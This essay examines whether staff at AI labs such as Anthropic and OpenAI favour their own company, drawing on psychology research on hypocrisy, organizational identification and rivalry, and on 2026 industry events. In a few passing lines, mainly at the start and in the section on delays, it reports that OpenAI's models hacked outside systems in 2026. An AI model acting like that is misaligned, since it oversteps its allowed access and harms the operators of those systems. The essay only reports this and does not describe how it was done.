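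OpenAI's models also hacked outside systems in 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. An Anthropic employee who blames a configuration error for the incidents at Anthropic and reckless leadership for those at OpenAI fits the pattern. But the ignored warnings are a real difference if nobody at Anthropic ignored similar ones. The employee should try to find out whether anyone did before judging the two companies differently.

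### Excusing the same unfair act

Explanations can differ because the groups behave differently. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno ruled this out in *Moral Hypocrisy* (2007). They asked participants to divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and another person. Participants could let a computer assign the tasks at random or choose for themselves. Nearly all who chose for themselves took the easy task and then rated how fairly they had acted.

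Other participants watched someone else make the same selfish choice. They judged a stranger more harshly than people had judged themselves. They judged members of their own group, which the experimenters had formed arbitrarily, about as leniently as people had judged themselves, but they did not extend that leniency to members of the other group. The act was identical in every case, so its merits could not explain the difference in judgments.

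In a 2008 follow-up, Valdesolo and DeSteno asked some participants to keep a string of digits in mind while rating their own behavior. These participants judged themselves as harshly as they judged others, which suggests that people need spare attention to come up with excuses. The follow-up tested only leniency toward oneself. If the result also holds for groups, thinking harder about a rival's decision will not necessarily make a researcher fairer to it, since the researcher may spend some of that thought finding reasons why their own lab was different.

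The experiments concern a small selfish act by an individual, and a company's safety policy is far more complicated. That complexity could increase the bias, because almost any two corporate decisions differ in some way that a loyal employee can cite to justify judging them differently.

### Misconduct for the employer's benefit

Identification can also affect what employees are willing to do. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed working people about acts that are wrong but help the employer, such as exaggerating the quality of its products or withholding negative information about them. Employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do such things only if they also believed strongly that people should return favors.

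Many lab employees have received a great deal from their company, including interesting work, colleagues they admire and in many cases a fortune. A researcher who feels strongly obliged to return the favor might therefore leave an embarrassing result out of a talk, or describe a safeguard as more reliable than it is. Umphress and her colleagues relied on self-reports and did not study AI labs. Their finding is still a reason to discount praise from very loyal staff, since some of it may be a favor to the company.

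### Promises to pause

Two policy changes allow a close comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The revision allowed it to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

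Anthropic published an exception much like OpenAI's six months before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Anyone at Anthropic who took OpenAI's clause as a sign of bad faith would have had to overlook this footnote.

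In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also said that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged all three companies by the same standard and, according to Axios, called such changes "moving the goalposts".

On paper, the differences between the two changes favor OpenAI, because its requirements stayed in force unless a rival's behavior triggered the exception. In Anthropic's favor, a company that no longer expects to keep a promise is more honest if it withdraws the promise than if it adds a convenient exception. Amodei has defended Anthropic's change as necessary flexibility, and OpenAI could defend its clause in the same words. The two texts don't justify calling one company pragmatic and the other unprincipled.

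Exceptions of this kind also make favoritism more dangerous. To use OpenAI's exception, its staff must decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to their own. If they judge the rival too harshly, they will conclude that the condition has been met and lower their requirements. The rival's staff, seeing OpenAI's weaker safeguards, would then have a better reason to lower theirs.

### Delays and frontier releases

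In 2026, Anthropic delayed its next big training run, citing safety. OpenAI also paused training that year, after its models had hacked outside systems, and Altman said the company would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

A loyal Anthropic employee might credit Anthropic's delay to its values and OpenAI's pause to the pressure of events. Pettigrew describes this as one way people explain away another group's good behavior. The argument is partly fair, because stopping after an accident requires less foresight than stopping before one. However, Anthropic also had incidents that year, so the contrast is less clear.

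The share sale is easier to judge if we swap the names. Suppose Anthropic had postponed its sale on safety grounds, and OpenAI had gone ahead with a prospectus warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many people at Anthropic would probably have seen this as confirmation of what they already believed about the two companies. In fact, OpenAI postponed its sale, and Anthropic issued the prospectus and went public. The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, since Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. A prospectus has to list serious risks, so the warning isn't much evidence of candor or recklessness.

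Releases that push the frontier raise the same problem over a longer period. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Some early investors in Anthropic reportedly understood Amodei to mean that the company would not push the frontier with its releases. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

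That explanation appeals to circumstances, and it is reasonable if Amodei made no promise. OpenAI also had an explanation, that releasing models gradually gives society time to adapt. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is a real difference between the companies, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. That restraint justifies a better opinion of Anthropic's conduct that year, but it is little evidence about 2026, when both companies routinely release the most capable models they think they can.

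### OpenAI's training losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, also called training loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers show the model a passage and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. The score over *N* tokens is

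L = −(1/N) Σ log p

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Pachocki argued that the measure could inform shared safety standards and efforts to control the pace of development. He admitted that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for common safety measures was more urgent.

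The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

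Most outside commentators thought the disclosure was made in good faith. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it great and rare transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote that OpenAI had shared "More than Anthropic did!" Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, so he had no obvious loyalty to the company. Zarkesh also saw the disclosure as a gesture of good faith, though he thought OpenAI might expect to benefit from limits based on this measure.

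The competitive reading deserves to be taken seriously. The measure covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that accounts for much of what current models can do. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. A company limited only in pretraining could still advance by other means. Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because each lab divides text into tokens differently. A graph of accelerating progress is also good publicity for a company that needs investors.

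Amodei's call for regulation has also been explained as self-interest. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. An Anthropic employee who finds this cynical should hesitate before explaining OpenAI's disclosure the same way, and an OpenAI employee should hesitate before accepting it about Amodei. Outsiders sometimes apply the same standard to both companies. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that both seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

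OpenAI's disclosure is the stronger evidence of sincerity in one respect, because it put the company at a disadvantage immediately. OpenAI can't take its figures back, and it published them without any assurance that others would do the same. A call for regulation has few consequences for a company until a law passes, although it can make the company enemies in government before then. Anthropic has said it would rather track models' capabilities directly, but according to Mowshowitz it had not named a specific alternative measure. It may have good scientific reasons for its preference, but its staff should still ask whether they would accept those reasons from OpenAI if Anthropic had published first.

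OpenAI's later behavior could help decide between the two readings. Good faith would look more likely if the company kept publishing its scores when they were disappointing, or accepted a limit that would slow it down before it slowed its rivals. The competitive reading would look more likely if OpenAI published only flattering results and rejected any measure that included later stages of training.

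### "You can't do safety from second place"

The remark about second place, which appears in Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, has been repeated without its context. Calvin attributes it to Anthropic and places it after the White House accord, but he does not name the speaker, so the list does not support quoting it as Amodei's own words.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord on September 29, 2026. Basu describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". The claim to need first place came just after Anthropic had joined its rivals in promising to police themselves, when it was likely to sound especially bad.

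Read charitably, the remark restates the case for the race to the top, which Amodei told Calvin works far better when the company practicing it is "at the frontier". But a company can be at the frontier without being first. Taken literally, the remark also implies that only the leading lab can do useful safety work, which would give every lab the same reason to race.

If Altman had said it, many people at Anthropic would probably have taken it as an admission that OpenAI cared more about winning than about safety. Some might reply that Anthropic's record justifies a more charitable interpretation. That reply is legitimate if it rests on particular things Anthropic has done and OpenAI has not, but circular if it rests only on the belief that Anthropic is the careful lab.

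### Would the judgment survive swapping the names?

The name-swapping experiment described earlier can do more than detect a double standard. It can also separate favoritism from a justified difference in trust. For the staff of each lab, call *d* their average rating of the invented decision when the researchers name A as its maker, minus their average rating when the researchers name B. If *r* is the difference that the labs' records justify, and each group favors its own lab by *g*, then

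d_A = r + g  and  d_B = r − g

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives *r*. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives *g*. Suppose A's staff rate the decision 3 points higher when A made it, and B's staff rate it 1 point lower when A made it. Then *r* = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and *g* = (3 + 1)/2 = 2. A has earned 1 point more trust than B, but its staff give it 3 points more.

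This assumes that the two groups are equally biased and know the same things about both labs. If they aren't equally biased, the experiment gives only the sum of their biases, which here is 4. An impartial panel could supply *r*. If the panel rated the decision 2 points higher when A made it, *r* would be 2, and A's staff would be biased by 1 point and B's by 3.

A person thinking alone can't forget which lab made a decision, but they can choose a rule before applying it. For example, a researcher might decide that a company deserves credit for publishing information that helps its rivals, even if the company also benefits, and then apply that rule both to OpenAI publishing training losses and to Anthropic publishing safety research. If the rule gives an unwelcome answer about a rival, the researcher can change it, but must then accept what the new rule implies about their own lab. Anthropic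 acknowledges in *Core Views on AI Safety* that its work on AI may bias its expectations about how fast the technology will advance. Its staff have at least as much reason to suspect bias in their opinions of competitors.

Some of the same people have made similar decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Many researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November. Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's future founders, worked at OpenAI at the time. Seven years later Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models, also for fear of misuse. A critic could reasonably judge the later decision more favorably, because Anthropic was giving up sales and much of its lead, while OpenAI in 2019 had no product to delay. That judgment depends on what each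 company gave up, so it would be the same if OpenAI had built Mythos.

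## Whether prestige and a moral mission inflate members' view of their organization

Lab employees also have a view of how highly outsiders, such as friends, journalists and investors, regard their company. Researchers call this view perceived external prestige. It isn't a bias in itself, since a lab may deserve admiration. But it may lead staff to identify more strongly with the lab, and stronger identification may lead them to think better of it than the facts support.

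### The mirror of other people's opinions

In their 1994 model, Dutton and colleagues distinguish an organization's reputation, which is what outsiders actually think of it, from what its members believe outsiders think. Members use this belief to judge how they themselves look to others. If they think they look good, they identify more strongly with the organization, because belonging to an admired organization lets them think of themselves as capable and good. Strong identification also leads members to think better of the organization and to believe that outsiders think better of it too.

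One of their examples is the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, whose bus terminal had become a shelter for homeless people and drew criticism from the press. An employee described how a colleague who ran the Lincoln Tunnel, and had nothing to do with the terminal, would go to a neighborhood cookout and hear someone ask how he could stand the place. A manager said that staff thought they did things a little better than other public agencies, so criticism made them nervous. Safety researchers probably have many conversations like the one at the cookout, since a lot of their friends work in AI and have opinions about every lab.

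Members can also misjudge their organization's reputation. Dutton and colleagues cite research on Dow Corning Wright, a maker of silicone breast implants, whose top managers seemed unaware of how badly its reputation had suffered. This delayed the company's response to the crisis.

### Being admired and being listened to

The 1994 article offers propositions rather than new data, but Mael and Ashforth's earlier alumni survey provides some data. Its respondents identified more with their college if they thought others respected it. Those who identified more also put a higher priority on donating to the college and were more inclined to advise a son to go there.

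Smidts, van Riel and Pruyn (2000) later compared prestige with communication within a company in *The Impact of Employee Communication and Perceived External Prestige on Organizational Identification*. They sent questionnaires to 775 employees of a large financial services organization and got 402 back. Employees rated how well they thought outsiders regarded the organization. They also rated its communication climate, which covers whether colleagues and managers are open with them, take them seriously and give them a say.

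An increase of one standard deviation in perceived prestige went with an increase of 0.42 standard deviations in identification, and the same increase in communication climate went with an increase of 0.52. Together the two ratings accounted for 61 percent of the variation in identification. Smidts, Pruyn and van Riel (2001) reported results from three organizations in the published article of the same name. They found that the relative importance of prestige and communication differed between the organizations, and attributed this to differences in the companies' reputations.

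The working paper suggests that prestige may matter more in companies with famous and respected brands, which would include most frontier labs. But if the overall pattern holds at those labs, a researcher at Google DeepMind may feel attached to it mainly because managers listen, regardless of public opinion. Such a researcher might still overrate the lab, but press criticism would weaken the attachment less.

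### Which designs can show cause

Smidts and colleagues warn that they collected all their data at one time, so the causation may be reversed. Employees who already love the company may assume that everyone else does too. People who tend to rate everything highly would also produce a correlation. The alumni survey has the same weaknesses.

Repeated surveys give better evidence than single ones. Weisman and colleagues cite a study of workers in India whose opinion of their organization's reputation predicted how strongly they identified with it a month later. The later identification can't have caused the earlier opinion, but identification before the study could have caused both. They also cite research on new employees in which changes in perceived prestige came with changes in identification. This is stronger evidence, because a lasting tendency to answer favorably would not make both change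 together. In another study, the link between prestige and identification was weaker among people who had been with their organization for more than ten years. Few people at frontier labs have been there that long, and nobody at Anthropic has.

Football results come closer to an experiment, because students have little influence on the score. In *Basking in Reflected Glory* (Cialdini, Borden and colleagues, 1976), observers at seven American universities counted how many students in psychology classes wore clothing with their university's name or emblem on each Monday of the 1973 season. The researchers divided each Monday's share of students wearing it by that university's highest Monday share. The result averaged 0.63 after wins and 0.44 after losses and ties. Clothing from other universities showed no such difference, so students weren't simply wearing more university clothing of any kind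 after a win.

Cialdini and colleagues then tested the motive by phone. They gave students a short quiz, told a random half that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly, and asked each to describe a game their team had won or one it had lost. Among students who thought they had done badly, 40 percent said "we" when describing a win and 14 percent when describing a loss. Among those who thought they had done well, the figures were 24 and 22 percent. Students who thought they had done badly seemed to be associating themselves with the team's success to repair their own image, although the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

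Jensen, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Forty years of BIRGing* (short for "basking in reflected glory"), repeated both studies. They confirmed the results of the clothing study but not those of the phone study, which leaves the explanation in doubt. According to Ohio State University's *Who won the big game* (2025), they made more than 3,200 observations at seven universities during the 2013 season. Students were more than twice as likely to wear their university's clothing after a win and 55 percent less likely after a loss.

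Success clearly causes people to display their membership more, but a student can wear a team shirt without believing anything false about the team. Likewise, if OpenAI's staff say "we" more often after their model tops a ranking, they are showing pride, which doesn't by itself mean they overrate the company's safety.

Prestige may mislead staff even when they feel no pride in it. Outsiders form their opinion of a lab partly from what it publishes about itself. If employees read the company's account of its own caution, then treat public praise based on that account as independent confirmation, they count the same evidence twice and become more confident without learning anything new. Outside opinions are better evidence when the people who hold them have checked something for themselves.

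### Narcissism in companies and in people

Some management scholars argue, in theoretical articles, that an entire company can have an inflated view of itself. Brown (1997), in *Narcissism, identity, and legitimacy*, argued that organizations protect their self-esteem in much the same way as individuals. They deny problems, make excuses, claim credit for successes while blaming failures on others, and feel entitled to special treatment. Duchon and Drake (2009), in *Organizational Narcissism and Virtuous Behavior*, argued that an extremely narcissistic organization has no moral identity and can't behave ethically, even if it doesn't intend to do wrong. They expected any formal ethics program it set up to have little effect on its behavior.

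Narcissism is a feature of a person's mind, and a company doesn't have one, so a lab can't be diagnosed as narcissistic. But the idea can be restated as a claim about the people who work there. Employees who draw part of their self-image from the company have a reason to protect its image, and may do so together in meetings and memos. Researchers could observe whether this happens.

A critic who applies the theory to a particular lab can make it almost impossible to refute, because a denial looks like a symptom whether or not the accusation is true. Duchon and Drake's claim about ethics programs is easier to check. The claim would fit a lab badly if the lab had repeatedly given up something valuable because of safety concerns. Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models and OpenAI's postponed share sale both count against applying the claim to those companies, though neither is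 conclusive.

*Narcissistic Organizational Identification* (Galvin, Lange and Ashforth, 2015) offers a theory of why some powerful individuals identify with an organization and also exploit it. In ordinary identification, a person feels part of the organization, while in the narcissistic kind, they see their own identity as central to what the organization is. The paper proposes that influence over an organization, a sense of owning it and a belief that others admire it usually lead to ordinary identification, but can lead to the narcissistic kind in people who are already narcissists. Founders of frontier labs meet the first three conditions, but this is no evidence that any of them is a narcissist. Few safety researchers have enough power for the theory to apply to them.

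In 2009, Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and her colleagues defined collective narcissism as an emotional investment in an unrealistic belief in the greatness of one's group, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. Respondents rate how far they agree with nine statements, for example that their group deserves special treatment and that criticism of it makes them angry. In five studies, people with higher scores were more aggressive toward other groups, partly because they saw those groups as threatening or insulting theirs. They thought highly of their own group but believed that others did not, unlike the proud employee in Dutton and colleagues' model, who feels good about the company because outsiders admire it.

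Researchers would have to adapt the questionnaire before using it at an AI lab. One of its statements is that the world would be a much better place if the respondent's group had a major say in it. Anyone who accepts the case for having a careful lab at the frontier would agree with that, even if they reached their view by weighing the risks dispassionately. The statements about resenting criticism and lack of recognition would be more informative, because accepting that case gives no reason to agree with them. No published study appears to have used an adapted version with lab staff.

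### Why morality matters more than success

Identification seems to depend on what people admire about an organization as well as how much they admire it. Weisman and colleagues describe a study in which employees identified more with an organization if they thought it was socially responsible, had good relations between managers and staff, and developed new products and services. Their view of its sales growth and profits made no significant difference. For chief executives, though, financial performance was associated with identification, perhaps because their fortunes depend on it more directly.

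In *Group virtue* (2007), Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto compared three good qualities that people see in their own groups: morality (honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness), competence and sociability. Participants considered morality the most important. Those who identified more strongly with a group also saw it as more moral, but not as more competent or sociable. This held for both existing groups and groups the researchers had created. Morality also affected people's pride in their group more than the other two qualities did.

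Favoritism may show more in what staff believe about their lab's intentions than in what they believe about its competence. An OpenAI researcher who identifies strongly with the company may freely admit that Google has the better model but be much less willing to admit that Google's leaders are more honest. Competence at building AI is easier to check, since companies publish test scores and customers can compare products. Honesty is partly a matter of motive, and staff can keep believing in their leaders' good motives through many disappointing decisions.

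People seem to overrate their own morality in particular. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on moral and other traits. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so rating themselves more favorably can be reasonable. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the difference this could justify and treated the rest as irrational. Nearly all participants inflated their moral qualities, and they inflated them more than their sociability or ability to get things done.

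Tappin and McKay studied how people judge themselves. People who see a company as part of themselves may judge it just as generously, but the study didn't test that. The result is also a problem for the theory that people think well of their group in order to think well of themselves. The irrational part of people's sense of moral superiority was not associated with self-esteem, so its purpose remains unclear.

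Almost every frontier lab offers its staff a moral reason to be proud. Anthropic's is caution, and OpenAI's is its stated mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it aims to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence rather than concentrate the technology in a few hands. xAI's emphasis on understanding the universe is less obviously moral, though Musk presented it as a route to safety. If Leach and her colleagues are right, the staff who identify most with each company will be the most convinced of its virtue. The effect may be strongest at Anthropic, because the claim to be more responsible than its rivals is central to its identity, but nobody has measured it at any of these companies.

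### Standing, recruitment and retention

Hiring records show which companies people want to work for, but not why. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire put two-year staff retention at 80 percent for Anthropic, 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta. It also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move.

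These figures fit the idea that a lab with a moral reputation finds it easier to attract and keep people. But Google DeepMind kept almost as many as Anthropic, although it belongs to one of the world's largest companies and was not founded as a more careful alternative to another lab. Anthropic may also simply have been a good place to work, and its employees had a strong financial reason to wait for the shares to rise. It was also growing very fast, so one would expect more people to move there than to leave.

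Money can make up for a lab's weaker reputation, at least for some people. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and several OpenAI researchers joined Meta that summer. Altman had reason to suggest that only enormous sums could tempt his staff, and the researchers may also have found the work attractive. If prestige and pay can replace each other, a lab with a good reputation will tend to recruit people who care more about reputation, and they would be the most affected if the lab lost it.

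### When a lab loses standing

If prestige drives identification, a public loss of standing should weaken it, unless members dismiss the critics. The prediction is easier to examine as a pair of equations. Let R be a lab's reputation, P the prestige its staff perceive and I how strongly they identify with it. If Δ stands for a change,

ΔP = kΔR + bΔI  and  ΔI = aΔP

Here *k* is the share of a change in reputation that staff take seriously, *a* is the effect of perceived prestige on identification, and *b* is the effect in the other direction. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

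ΔP = kΔR / (1 − ab)

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3 and the lab's reputation falls by one point. If staff take all the criticism seriously (*k* = 1), perceived prestige falls by 1/0.85, or about 1.18 points, and identification falls by half as much, 0.59. If they dismiss half of the criticism, identification falls by only 0.29, and if they dismiss all of it, neither perceived prestige nor identification changes. These numbers are invented, but they show that in Dutton and colleagues' model the feedback between prestige and identification makes a fall steeper, just as it does a rise. Strong identification therefore protects a lab from losing its staff's loyalty only if it also makes them more dismissive of critics.

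Staff at other organizations do seem to take some losses seriously. Weisman and colleagues cite studies in which employees reconsidered their identification after an environmental disaster, or identified less after a merger with a company that had a worse image. But Ashforth and colleagues note that people often find reasons for pride in even the most stigmatized groups, so prestige can't be the only source of identification.

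Anthropic provided a partial test in the autumn of 2026. Nolan reports that the AI safety community had been among the company's closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent members of the community broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public. On November 19, the day its shares began trading, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq in New York how unusual the company was and stressed its safety-first culture. The same day, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, who had resigned in September, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

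On the same day, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion. The company was losing standing with one group of outsiders but had high standing with investors, so the prediction depends on whose opinion its employees care about. Most of its early staff came from the safety community and should have felt the loss most. An engineer recently hired from a large technology company may have felt prouder than ever, at least until the company's value fell toward $1 trillion over the following week. That fall is a poor test of the effect of prestige because employees also lost wealth.

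The resignations are not a good test either. Coxon and Zarkesh left a company of more than 5,000 people, and both resigned before the share sale. Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, so it partly caused the loss of standing rather than resulting from it. Others may have lost some of their attachment but stayed for the work or the shares. A proper test would measure employees' identification before and after the break and record whose respect each of them wanted. A company-wide average could show no change even if attachment fell sharply among safety researchers, because new pride elsewhere could offset the loss.

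## Whether rivalry between labs makes the bias stronger

Anthropic has several competitors, but people who describe its distrust of other labs mostly talk about OpenAI. Ordinary favoritism would lead Anthropic's staff to underrate all competitors about equally, whereas rivalry could lead them to underrate one much more than the rest. That would be especially harmful if it was also the lab whose cooperation they most needed.

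### More at stake than the prize

*The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) distinguishes rivalry from competition. Two sides compete whenever one's success comes at the other's expense, even if they are strangers. Rivalry is a relationship with a particular opponent, whose defeat matters beyond the money or reputation at stake, and it can be one-sided. The paper gives the example of the basketball player Magic Johnson, who circled the games against Larry Bird's Boston team as soon as each new schedule came out.

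Kilduff and his co-authors tested the idea on American college basketball. Student sportswriters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly their own team felt rivalry toward each of the other teams in its conference. The final sample had 362 writers at 71 universities, and players and coaches at 11 of those universities gave very similar answers. The researchers then used Kenny's social relations model to separate the sources of variation in the ratings. About 50 percent of the variation came from particular pairings of teams, 26 percent from how much rivalry a team attracted from everyone, and only 5 percent from how much a team felt toward everyone. For example, Oregon State's writers gave the University of Oregon the maximum of 10, although their average for all opponents was 5.5.

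Rivalry was stronger between teams that were near each other, had similar records and academic standing, and had played each other often with about equal success. The long-term record predicted rivalry better than the last three seasons did, so a rivalry can apparently outlast the conditions that produced it. Successful teams also attracted more rivalry than weak ones.

The effect on play was small. Across 563 games, an increase of one standard deviation in rivalry went with 1.2 percent fewer points per possession and 4.5 percent more blocked shots, which suggests that players defended harder. Free throws, which nobody can defend against, were no less accurate, so nerves probably don't explain the lower scores.

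In a 2014 study of 82 amateur runners in 112 races, Kilduff found a larger effect. He identified rivals from past results, and the runners ran about 4.9 seconds per kilometer faster when a rival was in the race, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*. In Science News' *To do your best, find a rival*, psychologist Thomas Britt praised the design but said it did not quite prove that the rival caused the extra speed.

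Better causal evidence comes from programming contests that assigned competitors to rooms at random. *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026) analyzed a platform with 16,846 programmers. An increase of one standard deviation in the rivalry in a room raised a programmer's score by 4.3 points, about 2 percent of the average score. But rivalry lowered the scores of less skilled programmers and of those in danger of dropping to a lower status level.

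### Cheating a rival

Rivalry can also make people less honest. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) first examined 2,788 matches in Italy's top soccer league. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards when the teams came from the same city and 4.25 otherwise. Same-city teams are usually fierce rivals, but referees may also be stricter in these matches.

The experiments that followed don't have this problem. In one, 70 students at Ohio State University could earn 80 cents instead of 40 by lying to a student at another university, who was actually a computer simulation. Half of those told the other student was at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's traditional rival, lied, compared with 12 percent of those told the student was at Berkeley or Virginia. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much participants disliked the other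 university.

In another experiment, 101 adults played car dealers selling a piece of equipment, and could mislead the buyer about an offer they already had. Their opening messages were deceptive in some way 56 percent of the time when the buyer was a longtime rival and 33 percent of the time when the buyer was a new competitor. Outright lies about the amount of the offer were about equally common in both groups, and nearly all of the difference came from vaguer deception, such as calling a poor offer "very strong". If this carries over to AI labs, slanted descriptions of a rival's safety record would probably be more common than invented facts.

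In a final experiment, 243 people imagined making the same sale to someone they knew. Deception rose from 25 percent with an ordinary competitor to 47 percent with a personal rival. People said that their self-worth and status depended more on outdoing the rival, and that they cared more about whether they won than how.

None of these studies measured whether people misjudge a rival's merits. An older study came closer, in which Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril (1954) showed students a film of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. Princeton students saw more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth's players as Dartmouth students did. But the study didn't include a game between ordinary opponents for comparison, so it can't show that rivalry adds to normal favoritism. It probably does, because people whose self-worth depends on beating a particular opponent have more reason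 to think badly of that opponent.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic fit the pattern

OpenAI and Anthropic meet all the conditions for rivalry found in basketball. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco, sell chatbots and coding tools to many of the same customers, and recruit from the same small group of researchers. They compete again with every major release, and the lead changes often. Outside evaluators also give them similar safety grades.

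Anthropic and OpenAI also share a personal history that most basketball teams lack, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how its leaders were running it. Kilduff and his co-authors did not study rivals that had split from each other, so it is only a guess that a split intensifies rivalry.

### The exchanges of 2026

The two companies' leaders argued in public for much of 2026. In January OpenAI said it would test advertising in ChatGPT. On February 4 Anthropic released Super Bowl commercials in which people playing a chatbot interrupt personal advice with a sales pitch. Altman wrote on X that he had laughed, but he called the commercials "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised not to run ads of that kind. He also described Anthropic as authoritarian.

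On February 19, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and executives on stage joined hands and raised them. Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, raised their fists instead. Altman later said he had been confused about what was happening.

Eight days later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as the government was cutting off Anthropic over its limits on military use. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed much of OpenAI's approach as "safety theater". He apologized for the memo's tone.

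Altman's later criticism was less direct. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a few hold power with one in which it is widely spread. Later that year he said on a podcast that some people were so nervous about AI's risks that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* also reported that reading. The reading is plausible, but the remark would apply to many people, and journalists tend to favor stories about feuds.

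The tone changed on September 12, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called its direction correct at 7 p.m.

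On November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays within hours of each other. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model until at least January. He also promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. This distinguished it from OpenAI's pause in September, though he may not have intended the comparison.

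Altman and Brockman replied in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* by proposing a different kind of limit, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limit would rise over time, and developers would have to provide evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested tracking progress with perplexity, the measure OpenAI had just disclosed. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a rising limit could still constrain developers, but the essay leaves much to whoever decides when to raise it. Amodei's 14 days are easier to check, though they would slow research only slightly.

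The essays also differ on competition. Altman and Brockman wrote that it drives progress, gives people choices and helps prevent concentration of power. Amodei warned that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. Each position suits the company that holds it, but by November both companies were asking for limits on AI development. Their leaders were much further apart in February, when they were arguing about advertising.

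### Musk and Google DeepMind

Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is at least as bitter. He sued the company in 2024 and led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled it in February 2025. Altman responded with a mocking offer to buy Twitter for a tenth as much. That September, Musk's own lab, xAI, also sued OpenAI, alleging theft of trade secrets. The two labs were not evenly matched, and Musk's anger began years before xAI existed. Personal history seems to explain this case better than close competition does.

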